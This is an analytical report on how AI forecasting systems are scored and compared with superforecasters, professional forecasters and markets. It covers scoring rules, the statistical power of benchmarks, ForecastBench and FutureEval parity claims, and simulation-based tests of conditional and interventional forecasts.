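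The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if q equals p.

The log score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.99% on an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while the log score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The log score therefore suits questions about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, but a few wrongly recorded outcomes can dominate the result. Paleka and colleagues calculated that if 2% of outcomes are wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly, a forecaster does better by never going below about 4% or above 96%. Automated checking can get about 2% of outcomes wrong.

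The Brier score has the opposite weakness, in that it gives little credit for predicting rare events. Suppose a test has 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare-event question perfectly but answers 50% on every toss-up averages 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare-event question but cuts their toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures.

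For numeric questions, the standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be at most x, y is the actual result, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the result be at most x?" Suppose one forecaster says inflation will be exactly 3%, and another spreads their probability evenly from 2% to 4%. If inflation turns out to be 3%, the first scores 0 and the second 0.17. If it turns out to be 4%, the first scores 1 and the second 0.67, so admitting uncertainty gives a better (lower) score when the central guess is wrong.

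CRPS is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, so a test that mixes inflation rates with share prices needs a common scale. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a related measure, the weighted interval score, and divides it by the size of the actual result. This makes scores comparable across questions, but the measure is no longer strictly proper, because the same miss counts for more when the result is small. Forecasters therefore have a reason to predict lower values than they believe.

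### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* describes discrimination as consistently giving higher probabilities to outcomes that occur than to those that don't.

Take ten questions. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the last five.

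| Forecaster | First five | Last five | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Skilled | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Timid | 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The indifferent forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happened, but the forecasts are useless. The other three separate the two groups equally well and differ only in calibration. The columns fit together as

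Brier score = calibration error + 0.25 − discrimination

where 0.25 is the score for giving every question the overall rate of 50%. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the rate at which events happened in that group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Someone who knows that a system's forecasts are too close to 50% can use a formula to move them further away, as the AIA Forecaster does, but no such formula can supply missing discrimination. On *Bench to the Future 2*, the agent running on Grok 4.20 had the best calibration of four leading agents, with an error of 0.003, but the worst Brier score, 0.165. The Opus 4.6 agent had the best Brier score, 0.131, because its discrimination was higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.039 for the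 Grok agent.

A Brier score of 0.131 means little to most readers. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The skilled forecaster above scores 60, the same as someone who says 60% for every event that happens and 40% for every event that doesn't. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right, which is 80% for the skilled forecaster.

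Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it amounts to absolute error, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledged the mistake. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, so it is suitable for presenting results, but developers shouldn't train a model on it question by question.

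### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

An average Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. On an event with a 30% chance, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21, which would worsen their average.

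The simplest remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions that both answered. This is often impossible, because AI systems enter a running test at different times. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty, using a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes two ways of estimating question difficulty. For questions from datasets, it uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Suppose there are three question sets of equal size, and lower scores are better. Ana averages 0.10 on an easy set and 0.22 on a second set. Ben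 averages 0.18 on the second set and 0.28 on a hard third set. Ana has the better overall average, at 0.16 against 0.23, but the model ranks Ben ahead by 0.04 because he did better by that amount on the questions they share.

If Ana and Ben share no questions, this method has to compare them through other forecasters who answered some of each person's questions, and it assumes that those forecasters' skill stayed constant. A language model's knowledge becomes outdated, so later questions can look harder than they are, which makes newer systems seem better than they are. ForecastBench leaves models out of the estimate once they are more than a year past their cut-off. The method also assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone, but a question about this week's news is much harder for a system without web search. The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions in mid-2024,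 and AI systems now answer different ones, so Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the comparison extrapolated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the description is accurate.

For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's own Brier score as each question's difficulty. Before the average difficulty is added back, a forecaster who submits the market price on the due date scores zero, and one who beats the market scores below zero. Forecasters don't need to have answered the same questions, but the market price must be a good guide to difficulty.

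*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, found that this method favors forecasters who happen to get questions on which the market does badly. When the market's Brier score on a question was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only about two thirds of a unit higher. The effect on the superforecasters' score was negligible because their mix of questions happened to balance out.

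The other weakness comes from adding back the average difficulty, which changes as new questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, even though neither their forecasts nor their margin over the market changed. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

Adjusting the scores is still much better than using raw ones. In the institute's simulations, as Dominus reports, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

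### How many questions a test needs

Liptay and colleagues explain that a Brier difference of 0.01 is equivalent to being ten percentage points closer to the truth on every question, or fifty points closer on one question in 25. That is a useful advantage, but luck can easily hide it.

If two forecasters give probabilities p and q, their Brier scores on a question differ by

(p − o)² − (q − o)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2o)

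Only the outcome o is uncertain, and the standard deviation of this difference is at most the gap between p and q. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses this to show that the difference in average scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two forecasters' probabilities. By convention, a difference counts as detected if it exceeds two standard deviations. The following numbers use the upper limit δ/√N as the standard deviation and assume a true difference of 0.01.

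| Typical gap between forecasts | Questions for an even chance of detection | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 | about 800 |
| 20 points | 1,600 | about 3,200 |
| 30 points | 3,600 | about 7,300 |

Results on *Bench to the Future 2* roughly fit the middle row. Over 1,417 questions, the Opus 4.6 agent beat the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.021. Liptay and colleagues report that their benchmark can detect differences of 0.004, but this interval is so wide that their claim can be true only for forecasters whose predictions agree more closely than these two agents' do.

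By the same arithmetic, the 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting was weak even without leakage. It rested on a score difference of 0.0018 over 177 questions. If the system's forecasts typically differed from the crowd's by ten percentage points, chance alone could give the score difference a standard deviation of up to 0.0075, about four times the claimed advantage.

These figures assume that forecasters are compared question by question, which cancels out most of the effect of question difficulty. Separate error margins for each forecaster's average would be much wider. The figures also leave out the randomness of language models, which can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. A developer who compares a single run of one system with an average of several runs of another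 could therefore mistake the benefit of averaging for skill.

Most importantly, the figures assume that the questions are independent. One test in the AIA Forecaster report has 1,610 questions, but they come from 322 markets, each asked about on five dates. All five versions of a question share one outcome, so if the forecasters disagree in much the same way on each date, the test gives little more information than 322 independent questions would. Its margin of error is then more than twice what it would be with 1,610 independent questions.

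## Comparing AI forecasters with people and markets

In 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 ForecastBench questions to superforecasters, members of the public and 17 language models. The superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001), and the best models did about as well as the public's median forecast. By early 2026, the gap to the superforecasters had narrowed to 0.017 Brier points. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated this gap with about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026. The first announcement of parity came in July of that year.

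### The ForecastBench result

Each ForecastBench round now has 500 questions, half market questions and half dataset questions. A system's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the two halves. Developers who enter the main leaderboard may use any tools. Their systems appear on it 50 days after their first forecasts, once enough questions have resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would still produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction,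 41% of the time. By convention a difference is significant only if p is below 0.05, so none of these differences is significant. The lower p-values are weaker evidence of parity, though, because at 0.14 luck would produce such a gap only about one time in seven.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. In August it scored 76.6 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up records.

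That lead is much too small to rely on. The superforecasters' market score comes from 57 resolved questions, which together carry as much weight in their overall score as their 521 dataset questions. According to Dominus, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but the 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin alone runs from 0.002 to 0.035. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December.

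### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the other main comparison, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026, when 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

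Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their track records on the site, and they answered 99 of these questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the professionals had not answered, because choosing them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

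The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 66%. If it happens, the bots score −9.5. If it doesn't, the probabilities that count are 40% and 34%, and the bots score +16. Because the score is logarithmic, a single confident mistake can decide a season. If the bots gave 1% and the professionals 10% to something that happened, the bots would score −230 on that question. Over 99 questions this would lower their average by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap in spring 2026.

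| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), except for the interval, which is approximated from the p-value. The spring p-value is double the one-sided 0.247 that Metaculus published, to make it comparable with the others.

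The summer gap of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to the bots giving 49.9% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was equivalent to 41% against 50%. The intervals for that quarter and for spring 2026 are far from overlapping, so the bots have almost certainly gained on the professionals, even allowing for the change of questions.

### Why a high p-value doesn't prove equality

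A p-value of 0.935 means that the observed gap is small compared with how much luck could have moved it, not that there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. The true gap could still be considerable. The summer interval includes both a 6.5-point lead for the professionals, which is more than half of their significant lead in the third quarter of 2024, and a six-point lead for the bots.

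A worse test is also less likely to detect a difference. With only ten questions, almost every system would be indistinguishable from superforecasters. To support a claim of equality, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole interval lies inside that limit. Neither 2026 season meets this standard with a limit of three points. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions, or roughly 400 instead of the 99 that the professionals answered in spring.

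The summer result doesn't show an advance over spring either. The bots' score improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), and the spring interval was narrower.

Bots did less well in Wilson's comparison of individual forecasters. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The bot team's near-tie with the professionals also depended on selecting the best bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

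### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment is the most prominent critic of ForecastBench's parity claim. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has a clear commercial interest in the answer, but its main objections are about the design of the comparison and can be judged on their merits. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their 2024 forecasts in a single round, working largely alone and with little updating. AI developers have had two years to improve their systems. Good Judgment also cites its own earlier research, in which teams consistently beat individuals.

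ForecastBench in effect tests whether an AI system can achieve the same margin over the market on other questions as superforecasters achieved on their 57 questions in 2024. The age of the superforecasters' forecasts doesn't in itself bias this comparison, but the comparison fails if the market has since become easier or harder to beat, or if people have become better forecasters, perhaps with the help of AI. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate, so a superforecaster using today's tools might well beat the 2024 baseline.

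FutureEval avoids most of these problems, because its professionals make new forecasts every season and can talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had always led "by a large margin". That held for the four seasons in the published comparisons, but the results from the two 2026 seasons don't support it. The frozen baseline therefore can't be the only reason AI systems now look so strong.

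The opposite objection is that ForecastBench's human baseline is too high. A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute complained that it compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A median is usually more accurate than most of the forecasts behind it, because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%. On average, the first and third forecasts score 0.04 Brier points worse than the median of 70%, which has the best possible expected score.

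This objection is much weaker now, because the leading AI entries also combine forecasts. Bastani and colleagues report that xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from one model, and that Cassi's combined several models. Eight forecasts from one model still vary less than forecasts from eight people, since runs of the same model tend to share the same mistakes. The fair comparison depends on what the system would replace. Someone deciding whether to replace a hired team should compare the system with the team's median, and someone who would otherwise ask one expert should compare it with one expert.

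Superforecasters also warned, in a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that with enough entries, one will eventually pass by luck. If 20 systems each had a 5% chance of a lucky pass, and their luck was independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 64%. ForecastBench had tested 527 entries by August 2026. Their luck is far from independent, because many of them use the same models and answer the same questions, but the highest score among hundreds is still likely to overstate that entry's skill.

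The parity claim doesn't depend on one entry. Systems from several developers reached about the same level, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions by July. Several of these submissions came from the same developer, so they are not 17 separate successes. FutureEval addresses selection bias more directly by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and testing it on another.

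### How far copying the market gets

ForecastBench shows entrants the price of each market question from ten days before forecasts are due. A system could therefore submit that price without doing any forecasting of its own. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which gives this concern some basis.

In August 2026, Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score. The market's price on the due date had an average Brier score of 0.0769. The displayed price was ten days older and worse by 0.0076, which gives 0.0845. The copier's Brier Index is then

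100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.93

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the displayed price | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the scores of ForecastBench's own models by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a baseline that copies the price. A score of 68 here means that the model's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the price, though it may look respectable when compared with 50.

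Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market. The test resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average could vary by chance, then corrected for the number of entries, aiming to keep false alarms to 5% of the differences flagged. By this standard, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

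The scores subtract the market's error on the due date, but entrants saw only an older price. Dominus therefore isn't quite right to describe the 442 entrants as losing to the price they were given, because some may have improved on that price while falling short of the newer one. Comparing entrants with 70.93 is a fairer test of what they added, though it doesn't allow for luck.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the due-date price if each is tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that testing them alone is legitimate because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good defence for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human standard, but a weaker one for Cassi, which drew attention because it had topped much the same data. We would expect about two of the roughly 90 strongest entries to be significantly ahead of the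 market by chance alone, which matches the number found.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying prices doesn't explain how Cassi's system matched people. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% was about right. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying either, since good research can lead to the same number. But Cassi's system does use prices deliberately. If its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that the version with this step did better by nearly 0.01 Brier points.

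The more serious limitation is that these scores measure how well people and AI systems correct a market price, which often leaves little to correct. In half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The scores are much weaker evidence of how either would do on questions that no market covers, where decision-makers most need a forecaster. Good Judgment adds that some market questions hardly need judgment about novel events. An example is whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

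The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low nineties. This fits the view that AI systems follow markets and the best people can improve on them. The evidence is weak, though, because the Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year and the AI system was backtested.

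### Models and the systems built on them

It matters whether a claim of parity concerns a language model or a harness built around one for forecasting. Cassi's harness breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. In early 2026, a simpler harness from xAI tied with Cassi's for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 web search, search of posts on X and a programming tool, then averaged the model's eight forecasts.

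Metaculus measures how much a harness helps by running many models as plain bots, with the same short prompt and a simple news search. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with more elaborate harnesses beat their plain counterparts by 5 to 11 points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good harness is equivalent to about nine months of model progress. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the top five ranked where they did partly through luck. Metaculus's best plain bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, which suggests that developers have become better at building harnesses.

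A model's settings can affect its score as much as its harness does, so a result is hard to interpret unless the settings are reported. With the same prompt and news source, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other plain bots when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. The longer-reasoning version won in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots, shows how a ranking can overstate how well a plain model forecasts. In spring 2026, a bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most entrants skipped many questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot also placed 33rd, in the lower half. A specialised system from the company Preseen came third in the same Cup. By August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first.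 In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are about six months behind specialised systems, and he expects the general models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. He also writes that AI forecasters already "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. FutureEval's results support the claim that the best bot team is roughly equal to the best people, but they are not good evidence that it beats them.

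Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast. Lightning Rod trained Foresight-32B on questions whose answers were already known. According to Metaculus, the model scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions excluded from its training, compared with 0.211 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model. It also reached first place on sports questions in Prophet Arena, a benchmark of live questions introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus found that several small models had improved through such training, but none had matched the best general models of its time.

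## Testing forecasts of what an intervention would cause

ForecastBench and FutureEval test predictions of what will happen, but someone deciding on a law, a drug or a grant needs to know what the decision would change. The obvious method, comparing a conditional forecast for each choice, can be badly misleading even when both forecasts are correct.

### Why correct conditional forecasts can mislead

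In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, asked Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training the most advanced AI models. If the US legislated a pause before the end of 2026, the model gave a 62% chance of an event caused mainly by AI that did more than $1 billion of damage. If the US didn't, it gave an 8% chance. Most readers would conclude that a pause makes such a disaster almost eight times as likely.

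The model reasoned quite differently. It gave the legislation a 1.5% chance, and wrote that a Congress and president opposed to a pause would change their minds only after something drastic. A world with a pause was therefore "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and the same shock would make large damage likely. The pause is evidence of the shock, much as a prescription was evidence of severe illness in the hospital example.

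Some invented numbers show how little the two forecasts reveal about the pause itself. Suppose a shock has a 3% chance, and Congress passes a pause after half of all shocks and never otherwise. A disaster has a 62% chance after a shock and a 7.2% chance without one, and the pause makes no difference to either figure. The conditional forecasts are then 62% with a pause and 8% without. But the interventional forecast is the same whether or not someone imposes a pause:

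0.03 × 62% + 0.97 × 7.2% ≈ 8.8%

A pause could produce the same pair of conditional forecasts whether it prevented some disasters or caused some, so the 62% is close to useless for a senator deciding how to vote.

Alexander gives an election example of the same problem. If voters turn against the president's party in 2026 because the economy is bad, and it stays bad in 2027, an opposition victory will be correlated with a bad economy even if the winners do nothing to harm it.

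Even after the outcome is known, an evaluator can score at most one of the two conditional forecasts, because Congress either passes the pause or doesn't. What would have happened otherwise remains unobserved, as with the hospital's patients. Prediction markets have the same problem because they can pay out only on events that people can observe.

An evaluator can recover the missing counterfactual by running a simulation with and without the intervention, or by using a randomized experiment. Some forecasters instead try to word the question so that the answer is causal. This may improve the forecast, but it doesn't provide an outcome to score it against.

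### How ForecastBench-Sim replays a world

The November 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses three simulation programs. Micropolis is an open-source release of the city-building game SimCity, Freeciv is a strategy game in which civilizations found cities and fight wars, and Starsim models the spread of a disease. No person or language model plays the games. The cities in Micropolis develop without a mayor, and Freeciv's own software controls five rival civilizations.

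The procedure for an ordinary forecast is as follows.

1. Run a world to a chosen moment and save it. This is the snapshot, which in Freeciv comes at turn 60.
2. Write a report on the world's current state, the history of its main quantities and the events so far. The model sees only this report and the questions.
3. Ask about later moments, for example whether one civilization will capture a city from another by turn 120.
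4. Restore the snapshot and play on, 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time. The share of replays in which the event happens is q, its true probability.

For a conditional forecast, the evaluator reveals a fact about the period after the snapshot and counts only the replays in which that fact holds. For an interventional forecast, the evaluator replays the world with and without an imposed change, which gives ground truth for P(y | do(x)).

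If f is the model's forecast, its excess score is

(f − q)²

The excess score is the expected Brier score minus the part that no forecast can avoid. Suppose a fire breaks out in 300 of 1,000 replays, so its probability q is 30%, and a model's forecast is 50%. The model's excess score is 0.04 and a perfect forecast's is 0, so the replays rank the two correctly. A single real outcome would rank them wrongly 30% of the time, because whenever the fire happened the perfect forecast would score 0.49, worse than the model's 0.25. With 1,000 replays, the standard error in q is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small compared with the 20-point gap between the forecasts.

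Because the Brier score barely registers errors on rare events, ForecastBench-Sim scores those in excess bits, which come from the log score:

q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, a forecast of 5% costs 0.025 bits and a forecast of 15% costs 0.16.

An excess of zero may be unattainable, because the replays start from the complete saved state and the report omits much of it. Interpreting the scores therefore requires baselines. The main baseline is the base rate, the average probability of matching events in the other simulated worlds.

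### How models did in the simulated worlds

The institute tested 24 models, the strongest of which were Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available. Four models accepted only a reasoning budget, which it set at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), and four more offered no control over reasoning. The results therefore show how the models forecast with little reasoning, and probably understate what they can do.

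| Simulator and task | Baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, 983 events with probabilities from 5% to 95% | Base rate | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis, 940 rare events | Base rate | 16 of 24 |
| Micropolis, 940 rare events | Always answering 5% | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv, 750 events with probabilities from 5% to 95% | Base rate | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv, 300 rare events | Base rate | 9 of 24 |
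| Freeciv, 400 forecasts after a revealed fact | Base rate, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim, infections without a vaccine | Standard epidemic equations | 7 of 24 |
| Starsim, infections with a vaccine | Trend in other worlds, ignoring the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

Every model overestimated the rare events in Micropolis. The events' average true probability was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. This is partly because the institute selected events that turned out to be rare across the replays, and even a well-calibrated forecaster who saw only the report would tend to overestimate those. The constant forecast of 5% also benefits from knowledge of the range. But neither point can easily explain averages near 30%, and a third of the models scored worse than the base rate, which used no such knowledge.

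Freeciv was much harder. On events of middling probability, the best model had an excess score of 0.103, worse than the base rate's 0.074. The base rate has the advantage of drawing on thousands of replays of other games, none of which the models saw, but it doesn't account for the details of the game in question, which the models could read about in the report. The models most likely did worse because they misjudge how a typical game develops. More reasoning may help a little. When the institute raised the reasoning level of seven models by one step on 200 of these questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

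In the conditional task, models learned one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as a civilization's loss of three cities, and answered an earlier question again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they moved them by the wrong amount so often that their average score did not improve. For example, suppose the fact lowers a civilization's chance of leading the game from 60% to 45%. A model that moves its forecast from 60% to 20% has the direction right, but its excess score is 0.063, which is worse than the 0.023 it would have scored by keeping its old forecast.

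No model beat the base rate on this task either. The average model scored 0.119 and the base rate 0.064, even though the base rate doesn't take the new fact into account. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the new fact and didn't update on it would have scored 0.015. Most of the models' error was therefore already present in their first forecasts.

This task tests forecasts based on observed events rather than interventions. A civilization that loses three cities may have a strong neighbour, so the loss is a sign of weakness as well as a cause of it. To separate the two, an evaluator has to edit the saved game. An earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, from June 2026, tried this in Freeciv by switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. A civilization that gets rich by itself is probably well run, but adding gold makes it richer without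 changing how well it is run.

The June version also included a placebo, a condition with no real content. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed with the placebo (0.165 against 0.169) but rose to 0.360 with the switch to a republic, so the model was responding to more than the conditional wording. These tests were small demonstrations, and the November results include interventions only in the disease model.

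In Starsim, models were given a description of an epidemic in a region of 5,000 people and forecast how many more would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. The prompt then added a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population and cut the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, so their forecasts reflected its effect. They did best at 90% coverage, where there were few infections left to predict. Averaged over the three coverage levels, their excess CRPS was 153 people at day 40 and 191 at day 60.

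When forecasting an epidemic without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models did better than standard epidemic equations that used just the numbers in the report. So most models could have made better forecasts with the information they had.

Even the vaccination scores don't isolate skill at forecasting causal effects, because they measure the forecast of infections under vaccination, not of the vaccine's effect. Suppose 2,000 people would catch the disease without the vaccine and 1,200 with it, so the vaccine prevents 800 infections. A model that forecasts 2,500 and 1,700 gets this effect right but loses marks because its forecast under vaccination is 500 too high. A model that forecasts 1,200 in both cases gets a perfect score under vaccination, even though its forecasts imply that the vaccine does nothing. To measure causal forecasting, an evaluator should also score the difference between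 the two forecasts.

Simulators are simpler than the real world, but models made at least one error in both, which was to set the 75th percentile of their forecasts too low. Outcomes should exceed that percentile 25% of the time. They exceeded it 56% of the time in forecasts 150 turns ahead in Freeciv, and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles counts 20 weeks ahead.

### Predicting the results of experiments

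Randomized experiments allow a similar test in the real world. An evaluator can describe an experiment to a model, ask it to predict the result, and compare the prediction with what the experimenters found.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4's forecasts against the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how participants would respond under each condition, then took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

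A high correlation means that the predictions rise and fall with the real effects, but they can still be far too large or too small. Suppose four campaigns raise vaccination by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 5, 10, 15 and 20. The model gets every direction and the ranking right, and the correlation is 1. Yet its typical (root-mean-square) error is 11 points, while a forecast of no effect for every campaign would have an error of only 2.7. A health agency that relied on the model to fund campaigns worth at least five points would fund all four, although none of them has that large an effect. If the agency had already decided to run one campaign and only needed to pick the best, the predictions would lead it to the right choice.

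A model can give realistic answers and still misestimate an intervention's effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models imitate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages across 62 countries. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as those of simple regressions. Their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Choosing the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

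One cause seems to be that models expect people to act on their beliefs. Belief and action had a correlation of 0.11 among human participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The models Li and Ji tested are well behind current ones, so the size of the errors may be out of date. The difference between matching answers and matching effects still matters, because effects are usually small compared with the variation between people. Under the (f − q)² formula, missing a five-point effect entirely worsens a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0025, which a test of individual predictions can hardly detect.

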